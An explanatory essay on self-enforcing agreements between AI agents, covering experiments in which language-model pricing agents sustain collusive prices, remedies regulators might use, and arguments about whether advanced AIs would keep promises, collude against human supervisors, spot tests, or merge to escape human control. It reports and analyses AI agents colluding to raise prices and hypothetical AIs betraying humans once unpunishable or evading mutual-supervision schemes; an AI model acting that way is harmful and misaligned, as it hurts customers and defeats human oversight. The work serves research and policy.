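Keppo and colleagues studied whether collusion survives when sellers differ. In their model, two sellers follow grim trigger and choose between a collusive price and the competitive one. The agreement holds only if each seller's discount factor δ reaches the same threshold as in the prisoner's dilemma. The threshold rises with the collusive price, because a seller gains more by undercutting a higher price. The less patient seller therefore limits how high a price the two can sustain.

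The model also covers a seller that can't always see what its rival charged. If it notices cheating with probability ρ, the rival's threshold becomes

gain from cheating / (gain from cheating + ρ × loss from punishment),

where the loss is the difference between collusive and competitive profit in one round. With payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, this simplifies to 1/(1 + ρ). The rival needs a δ of 0.5 if the seller notices everything, 0.67 if it notices half of all cheating and 0.8 if it notices a quarter. If the seller never notices, no δ below 1 is enough.

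In the experiment, the sellers were copies of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and their prompts stated δ. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted (δ = 0) | 1.47 | about 0% |
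| Two patient (δ = 0.95) | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one doesn't | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learning program, fixed | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learning program, still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Larger and smaller language model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |

A seller with a δ of 0 doesn't care about being punished later, so the model predicts that a pair including one will charge the competitive price. Such pairs charged 10 per cent more, but that doesn't require an agreement or a threat. If the patient seller charges 1.65 whatever happens, the short-sighted one earns most in that round by charging about 1.55, because it doesn't have to go as low as 1.47 to undercut an expensive rival. The patient seller then makes 23.7 per 100 potential customers, compared with 22.3 if both compete. In the run that Keppo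 and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller averaged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60.

Unequal data removed the threat in a different way. In one run, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices settled on 1.60 and ignored the rival's attempts to lead prices upward. The better-informed seller noticed that its rival never reacted and settled on 1.55. The less-informed seller could still see its own sales, which fall when a rival undercuts it. With payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0 and a δ of 0.95, the formula requires only about a 5 per cent chance of detection, so the less-informed seller's failure to respond probably mattered more than its lack of data.

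The Q-learning programs had first trained against programs of the same kind. A fixed program can't change its behavior in response to a threat, and its punishments depend on habits formed with another partner. Calvano and colleagues found that each pair of programs coordinates in its own way, depending on its history. A program that is still learning could adapt in principle, but it needs far more than 1,000 rounds, and its random experiments look like cheating. These pairs never settled, so the table gives the lower of the two prices in the last round, which exaggerates the difference from the other rows.

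A larger and a smaller language model took 458 rounds to converge, compared with 195 for two large models, but the two pairs ended at nearly the same price. The larger model held its price fairly steady, and the smaller one gradually followed. A difference in ability may therefore help two agents settle on one of the many prices they could sustain.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient sellers. They measured every price against the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The last two columns use their demand formula for each number of sellers.

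| Sellers | Price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that number | δ needed for the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.62 |

In theory, collusion gets harder as sellers are added, because each seller's share of the collusive profit shrinks and an undercutter can take customers from more rivals. But three sellers did better than two, charging the full monopoly price, which is higher with three products because fewer customers would rather buy nothing.

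Five sellers never settled on a price, and the figure of 1.51 is the lowest price in the last round, still well above the competitive level for five. Impatience can't explain why they did worse than three sellers, since their δ of 0.95 was far above the 0.62 they needed. The difficulty seems to have been coordination, because five sellers have to settle on one price and a price war meant to punish one cheat also hurts the other four. As the market grew, the agents gave more defensive written reasons and often mentioned being undercut.

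The Q-learning programs also colluded less in larger groups, but the decline was gentler. Their profit gain fell from 85 per cent with two sellers to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

### Whether high prices show an agreement

Prices can also be high because sellers haven't yet learned to undercut each other. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning programs chose how much to produce. Programs with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than far-sighted ones did. They could not have been keeping an agreement, so their high prices were probably a mistake.

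Some language models make similar mistakes. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.92. That price drives away so many customers that each seller makes about 23.9 per 100 potential customers, compared with 22.3 from competing and 33.7 at the monopoly price. Two short-sighted sellers charged 1.05, barely above their cost, and made about 2.3. Neither pair maximised what its instructions told it to. Pricing above the monopoly level may reflect an attempt to cooperate, but it isn't evidence of a well-calculated agreement.

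Keppo and colleagues argue that the mechanism matters little for policy because customers pay the high price either way. But the mechanism affects how long the high price will last. If sellers keep prices up only because they haven't noticed that undercutting is profitable, one better-informed seller is enough to end the high price. If they keep prices up because they expect effective punishment for undercutting, the better-informed seller will keep its price up too.

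The evidence for a real agreement is strongest for the Q-learning programs. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, each program's pricing was an exact best reply to the other's, and on average the programs lost only about 0.2 per cent of their profit by departing from a best reply. But their responses after a price cut were very rarely exact best replies in every situation, so the equilibrium was seldom subgame-perfect. Researchers have shown that language-model agents mention price wars, that these mentions raise prices, and that δ matters when it falls to 0. The punishments measured for these agents are much weaker than those of the Q-learning programs. Forcing one language model to cut its price and tracing the response, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning programs, would give a clearer answer than analysing its notes.

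### Evidence from real and simulated businesses

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany. According to Keppo and colleagues, the study found that pricing software raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. That fits the theory, since a station can keep its prices up only if its rivals will respond by keeping theirs up. But higher margins don't show whether the software punished price cuts, because they could also come from programs that were slow to undercut one another.

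In most of these experiments, the agents could communicate only through prices. In 2026 Andon Labs published results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench, its test in which models run simulated vending-machine businesses. Fish and colleagues cite this as an experiment in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Talking lets agents agree on a price, and the five sellers above seem to have failed because they couldn't do this. Each agent still has an incentive to undercut the others afterwards, so how long a cartel lasts is better evidence of self-enforcement than the fact that it formed.

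The owners may not know this is happening. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it said it would not. Several merchants could each accept that answer in good faith and still charge collusive prices. In a 2026 speech, a US Justice Department official said that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### Who pays when the agreement holds

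Whether an agreement is self-enforcing depends only on the parties' payoffs. In the market with two sellers, raising the price from 1.47 to 1.80 earns the sellers together about 21 more per round for every 100 potential customers, while the customers lose about 29. The difference of 8 is lost because about 13 people who would have bought at the lower price no longer do.

The same conditions that make useful agreements hold, including patience, good records and the ability to recognise a partner, also help cartels. Regulators may therefore want some agreements between AI agents to fail. Garra compared three ways to make that happen. Warning the agents in their prompts lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Charging them expected damages that grew with the overcharge brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random, and so couldn't be influenced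 by threats, had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for that market.

Garra bases the damages on work by the economist Joseph Harrington. In Harrington's model, a fixed fine has no effect on the price a cartel eventually settles on, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower that price. The fixed fine is weak for much the same reason that a one-off penalty is weak against a lasting gain, since the cartel keeps earning the higher price after it has allowed for the fine. Prompts are easier to change than payoffs, and the anti-collusion instruction that Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini brought prices down almost to cost. But the firm that benefits from high prices usually writes the prompt, and outsiders would struggle to check it.

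Another option is to restrict the data that pricing agents can use. The US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which supplies pricing software, targeted the company's use of competitors' non-public information. Keppo and colleagues say their experiment with unequal data supports this approach. Such a rule would have to be narrow, because lawful agreements between agents also depend on shared records. A buyer needs to know whether a supplier kept its promises to others, but not what the supplier's competitors charged last week.

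## The arguments over advanced AI agents

The agents in these experiments were roughly equal. None could put a partner out of business for good, and none could look inside a partner to see what it would do next. People who write about far more capable agents expect one or both of these limits to change. Some expect such agents to break any promise that nobody can enforce. Others expect them to cooperate better than people do, often by means that would make relational contracts unnecessary. Nobody can test these predictions by experiment yet, but the conditions that apply to ordinary agents offer a way to check the arguments.

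### A party that nobody can punish

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a young AI that people could still shut down. It offers to spend a good share of its resources on a future they would like if they first let it grow into a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to break the deal, because by then nobody could punish it and it would probably not value promises for their own sake.

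The point about punishment follows from the condition for a one-off temptation, in which v is what a cheat loses in every later round. Once the AI has outgrown the people it dealt with, they have nothing left to withhold, so v is 0. Any gain from cheating is then enough reason for the AI to break the deal, however patient it is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the last round of a repeated game, and to the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once those nations could no longer resist.

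This step also applies between two AI agents. If one grew so strong that it had nothing to gain or fear from the other, the formula would give the same result.

Other strong agents might still be watching, and v would then include whatever they would withdraw from an agent known to cheat. But reputation only deters breaches that onlookers hold against the cheat. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could respect each other's property but not humans' property, much as nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen. The theory of reputation allows this, because a community can sustain either a rule that punishes every breach or one that ignores breaches against the weak. A weak agent's safety would therefore depend on which rule the strong agents followed.

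Yudkowsky and Soares's point about motive is harder to test. They trace human honor to natural selection, which could more easily give people a general distaste for cheating than a habit of keeping promises only when their reputation is at stake. They doubt that AI training would produce the same distaste. They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honorable people, but expect that a superintelligence would not.

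The last-round cooperation that Affonso found in Claude Opus 4.6 fits their view of weaker AIs. But his games never offered more than 4 points for defecting, so they don't show whether the tendency would persist if the reward were larger.

### Growing at the same pace

An agreement might last if neither side ever became strong enough to ignore it. The research organisation Forethought considers such a pact between the United States and China in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), and says the same reasoning could apply to companies and other groups. This case is relevant to AI agents because the two states also have no outside enforcer.

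In Forethought's example, two states each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each state cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer to agree on 5,000 each. The gain from a pact shrinks as the outcome becomes more predictable. At even odds the gain is 98 per cent of total resources, but it falls to about 9 per cent if one side has a 99 per cent chance of winning.

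To keep the pact, the two would grow in proportion and retaliate against any side that grew too fast. Forethought says that this can work if three conditions hold:

- Each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities well enough.
- Growth stays balanced, so that no single breach is decisive.
- Both sides are patient enough to care about future cooperation.

If a breach is decisive, v drops to 0, and the winner is in the same position as the young AI that has grown up. Observation and balance can partly make up for each other. Suppose two agents each grow by 10 per cent a month, and one must be twice as strong as the other to win. A cheat that secretly grows by 20 per cent a month needs eight months to become twice as strong, and one that grows by 50 per cent needs three. If keeping the pact is worth 50 to each agent, winning is worth 100, and being caught in time is worth 25, cheating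 has a higher expected value than keeping the pact when the chance of escaping detection is more than one in three.

| Months of secret growth needed to win | Monthly chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 8 | 13% |
| 24 | 4.5% |

Faster growth therefore requires much better monitoring. Forethought suggests that both sides could deliberately leave themselves open to attack, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences. A side would then need a much larger lead to gain from cheating, which moves the pact down the table. But Forethought also worries that a state could easily build up the key technologies in secret, which would make the arrangement too fragile.

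The patience condition protects agreements among advanced AI agents less than it seems to. Patience deters small breaches that bring a brief gain, such as running a few more data centres than agreed. But a patient agent has more reason to try for permanent control, because the risk of detection comes early, while the gain comes late and lasts.

Forethought's case for the pact also depends on how the parties value resources. Two states that care about orders of magnitude would both accept an even split as long as neither had more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning. An AI agent might instead value resources in simple proportion to their amount. It would then prefer racing for 10,000 to a certain 5,000 whenever it thought it had a better than even chance of winning. If the race destroyed a fifth of the prize, it would keep the pact until it thought its chance was above 62.5 per cent.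 Such agents would have much less reason to make the pact, and the leader would abandon it much sooner.

A pact with an expiry date would commit the parties to less, but Forethought notes that both might race for the best position before it expired, causing the pact to unravel. Forethought is fairly unsure whether a pact this important would be possible, though more hopeful than not. Some of its hope rests on AI systems that would carry out a side's promises even if that side later changed its mind, or on an enforcer that both sides build together. But it says human leaders might find these arrangements too strange and untested to rely on.

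### What honesty at low stakes proves

AI agents may have years of smaller dealings with each other before they face a decisive choice. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020), an essay on how AI systems could make their promises believable to each other, gives two reasons why those dealings would be weak evidence of how an agent will act when the stakes are high. An agent with very long-term aims would behave honestly while the stakes were low, whatever it planned to do later. And as the stakes rise in a contest for expansion, each agent expects fewer future dealings, because one of them may be able to eliminate the others.

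Rising stakes alone don't weaken an agreement. If all the payoffs in the exchange of data for tests grew by 10 per cent a round, a loss in the next round would count for 1.1 times as much, so agents with a δ of 0.495 would behave like agents with a δ of about 0.54. Their agreement would then hold, though it narrowly failed when the stakes were constant. A falling chance of another round, however, can make an agreement unravel even if no round is known to be the last.

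Replies to the essay suggest that honest behaviour at low stakes could still be evidence of honesty. If a clean record proved nothing, dishonest agents would have no reason to maintain one, and a clean record would then become good evidence. The likely result is that some dishonest agents stop pretending at each stage, so a clean record is stronger evidence the longer it lasts. Another reply is that agents could use their early dealings to arrange to settle important questions through many small decisions instead of a few large ones. Balanced growth works this way, but only if the agents set it up before any of them has a large lead.

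Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe other limits to repetition. Some games happen only once, as a nuclear war would. Cooperation can also break down abruptly. They cite a 2015 model by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network learn of defections through their neighbours. In simulations, a gradual change in conditions could suddenly reduce the group able to cooperate from everyone to no one. Advanced agents could therefore cooperate for a long time and then stop with little warning.

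### Why rivals might ally anyway

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI would have several systems supervise each other. These proposals assume that systems whose goals conflict with ours would probably also conflict with each other, and so have no reason to conspire. Critics answer that powers that hate each other often cooperate against a weaker party, as rival colonial empires did. In the critics' view, the strong parties don't need to trust each other or read each other's code. They talk to each other far more often than either talks to the weaker party, so they can improve on any offer the weaker party makes.

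This argument concerns repeated dealings, and the theory supports part of it. Suppose an alliance earns each of two agents 3 a day, and a supervisor offers a reward of 100 to the first one that reports it. At a δ of 0.99, the alliance is worth 297 to each agent in future earnings, so neither reports. At 0.95 it is worth only 57, so either would report. Agents that deal with each other over many matters can also pool them, which gives each more to lose by betraying the other. The supervisor could respond by offering a larger reward or by changing the pairs often enough to keep δ low.

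The argument is weaker for the period after the alliance has won. The agents would then have no common opponent, and the faster-growing one might soon be able to take the other's share. If both foresee this, each has a reason to break the alliance earlier. Colonial empires also fought many wars against each other. Frequent talks help the agents agree on terms and clear up mistakes, but they also make it easier for a cheater to talk its way out of punishment.

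The online discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) includes a more general argument, that sufficiently intelligent AIs would recognise that coordination gets them more of what they want and would be clever enough to overcome the obstacles. Recognising the benefit isn't enough, since people in a prisoner's dilemma recognise it too and still have a reason to defect. Whether AIs could overcome the obstacles depends on which abilities improve fastest, since greater intelligence should help agents deceive as well as detect deception. So the argument needs a specific method that favours honest agents, and supporters have proposed several.

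### Reading each other's reasoning

Yudkowsky and Soares think that two superintelligences could make deals with each other that people could not join. Each would read the other's mind and check that it would keep its side. This differs from their argument about punishment because the deal would work in a single round, with no future dealings.

They base this argument on work at their institute, MIRI, on programs that can read each other's source code before they play a prisoner's dilemma. One of these programs, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Suppose each program gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. No program can get the 5 by cheating FairBot, because FairBot defects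 unless it has proof of cooperation. A program playing against FairBot can get 3 if it provably cooperates, and at most 1 otherwise.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe simpler programs. The oldest cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so any difference in the code prevents cooperation. Another, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, cooperates unconditionally 1 per cent of the time and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. Two copies of this program cooperate after about 100 nested runs on average. A program that always defects against it scores an average of 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04.

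Similar agents might be able to cooperate without reading each other's code. Suppose agent A thinks there is a probability m that agent B, trained in the same way, will make the same choice as A. If A treats its own choice as evidence about B's, it expects 3m from cooperating and m + 5(1 − m) from defecting, so it cooperates if m is at least 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since A's choice doesn't cause B's, and on the standard view A should defect whatever m is.

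Real AI systems are harder to read than these programs. *Commitment and credibility* points out that today's methods produce large, opaque networks, and that independently trained AIs may understand each other less well than people do, because people share an evolutionary history. An agent could also secretly change something in its surroundings that would later let it cheat, and only then make itself readable. Yudkowsky and Soares use formal proofs as a stand-in for more general reasoning and don't expect real AIs to rely on them. Their claim is about superintelligences, and it tells us little about agents that can't yet understand each other this well.

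One reply to the essay suggests a test that needs less understanding. Agent A could run a copy of B in an invented situation where B has a chance to betray it, and see what the copy does. Conitzer and Oesterheld examine a similar case. A can send B 10 dollars, which become 30 on the way, and B can then send back 15. Suppose A tests a copy of B with probability s, refuses to deal if the copy keeps the money, and otherwise sends the 10 dollars. If B can't tell a test from a real deal, it must behave the same way in both. Sending back 15 leaves it with 15, while keeping everything earns it 30(1 − s) on average, so B does at least as well by sending back 15 if s is at least one half. The test fails if B can spot it, and a more capable agent may be better at spotting tests.

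### Merging goals

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI coordination since the 2000s, proposes that AIs remove the conflict of interest between them by merging. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they must bargain, enforce contracts and put up with what each hides from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but must monitor managers whose interests differ from the owners'. Two AIs could merge without that conflict by building a new AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and transferring everything they own to it. They would need to check the new AI only while building it, which Dai thinks would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

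Dai sees enforcement as the main obstacle to cooperation among people. Everyone in a large company might gain if all stopped shirking and playing office politics, but nobody can enforce such a deal. Countries face the same problem. Suppose two countries know that the stronger has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost each a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead of fighting. But if the stronger country lost the roll, it could still attack, so the weaker one would end up defeated 99 per cent of the time.

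If Dai is right, merging would remove the need for self-enforcing agreements, because the agents would no longer be separate parties who could cheat each other. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), he concludes that such AIs would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Others reply that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees and that current AIs can't merge at all.

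Merging also makes bargaining more important, because the agents must agree on weights that the merged agent will apply permanently. In Fearon's model, parties bargain harder when they expect the deal to last, so better enforcement could prolong standoffs. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that bargaining between AI systems could fail catastrophically even if each system served its own developers faithfully, and that we can't safely leave the problem for the systems to solve. He thinks developers are better placed to coordinate on a solution in advance. Letting agents read each other's code doesn't settle the terms either, since programs that can do this can sustain as wide a range of outcomes as repeated play can.

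### When agents would still need relational contracts

All these routes require the agents to cooperate, by opening themselves to inspection or handing over their resources, while either could still cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences could supervise the building of a third that both trust, then give it power a little at a time. Until the third agent is strong enough to hold them to the deal, the handover must be self-enforcing.

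Suppose each of two agents holds 100 units of resources. A unit is worth 1 to its owner but produces 1.5 when the new agent holds it, and the new agent divides the proceeds equally between the two. If both hand over a unit, each ends up with 1.5. An agent that keeps its unit while the other hands one over gets 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. Withholding gains an agent 0.25 a unit immediately but loses it 0.5 for every unit that each would have handed over later. If they transfer half of what they have left in each round and the discount factor δ is 0.9, an agent that withholds its first 50 units gains 12.5 and loses future gains worth about 20. Both amounts halve with each later round, so the loss from withholding always exceeds the gain.

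With a fixed number of tranches, cooperation would unravel backwards from the last one, but the new agent can prevent this. After one round it holds 100 units and each founder holds 50, so it may already be able to penalise a founder that stops contributing. If so, it acts as an external enforcer from then on, and the relational contract is no longer needed. If one founder cheats in the first round, it keeps 100 units, while the honest founder and the new agent hold 100 between them. The plan is dangerous if the cheat can win from that position, because a single breach would again be decisive.

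Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a related method, in which two parties take turns permanently giving up options. Each verifies the other's last step before taking its own, and takes it because this leads the other to continue. AI agents might do this by alternately committing lines of code that rule out certain moves. The method can't always reach a good outcome, and working out whether it can is computationally hard in general.

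The new agent might only verify promises and leave punishment to others. *Commitment and credibility* considers an arbitrator of this kind with far more computing power than the agents it examines. Its advantage might have to be enormous, since human scientists still can't fully explain the nervous system of a nematode worm, which has only 302 neurons. The arbitrator would also have to grow as the agents did, and running it might take more resources than they gained from it.

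The cost of inspection matters even more in ordinary deals. At a δ of 0.495, the two agents that exchange data for tests can't sustain cooperation by themselves. Cooperating would be worth about 4 more to each of them than mutual defection, so an inspection that cost each agent more than that wouldn't be worth buying. At a δ of 0.594, they don't need an inspection. Inspection therefore suits large deals between agents that may never meet again, while frequent small deals could keep relying on the expectation of future deals.

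*Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on competition between great powers, predicts that AI will supply the enforcement that past treaties lacked. It argues that rivals unsure of winning would give up their hard power in return for a guaranteed share, leaving a single AI with a permanent monopoly on force. That AI would be an outside enforcer for later agreements, but the initial handover of power would have none unless the rivals had already built something to supervise it.

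Human control could also keep agents from merging. Dai noted in a 2019 post that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it apparently could not merge with one that doesn't, or with one that answers to different people in a different way. He thinks this puts such AIs at a competitive disadvantage. Until their owners agreed to share control, these AIs would have to rely on repeated dealings, deposits and records. Their partners would also have to judge whether the owners would let them keep their word.
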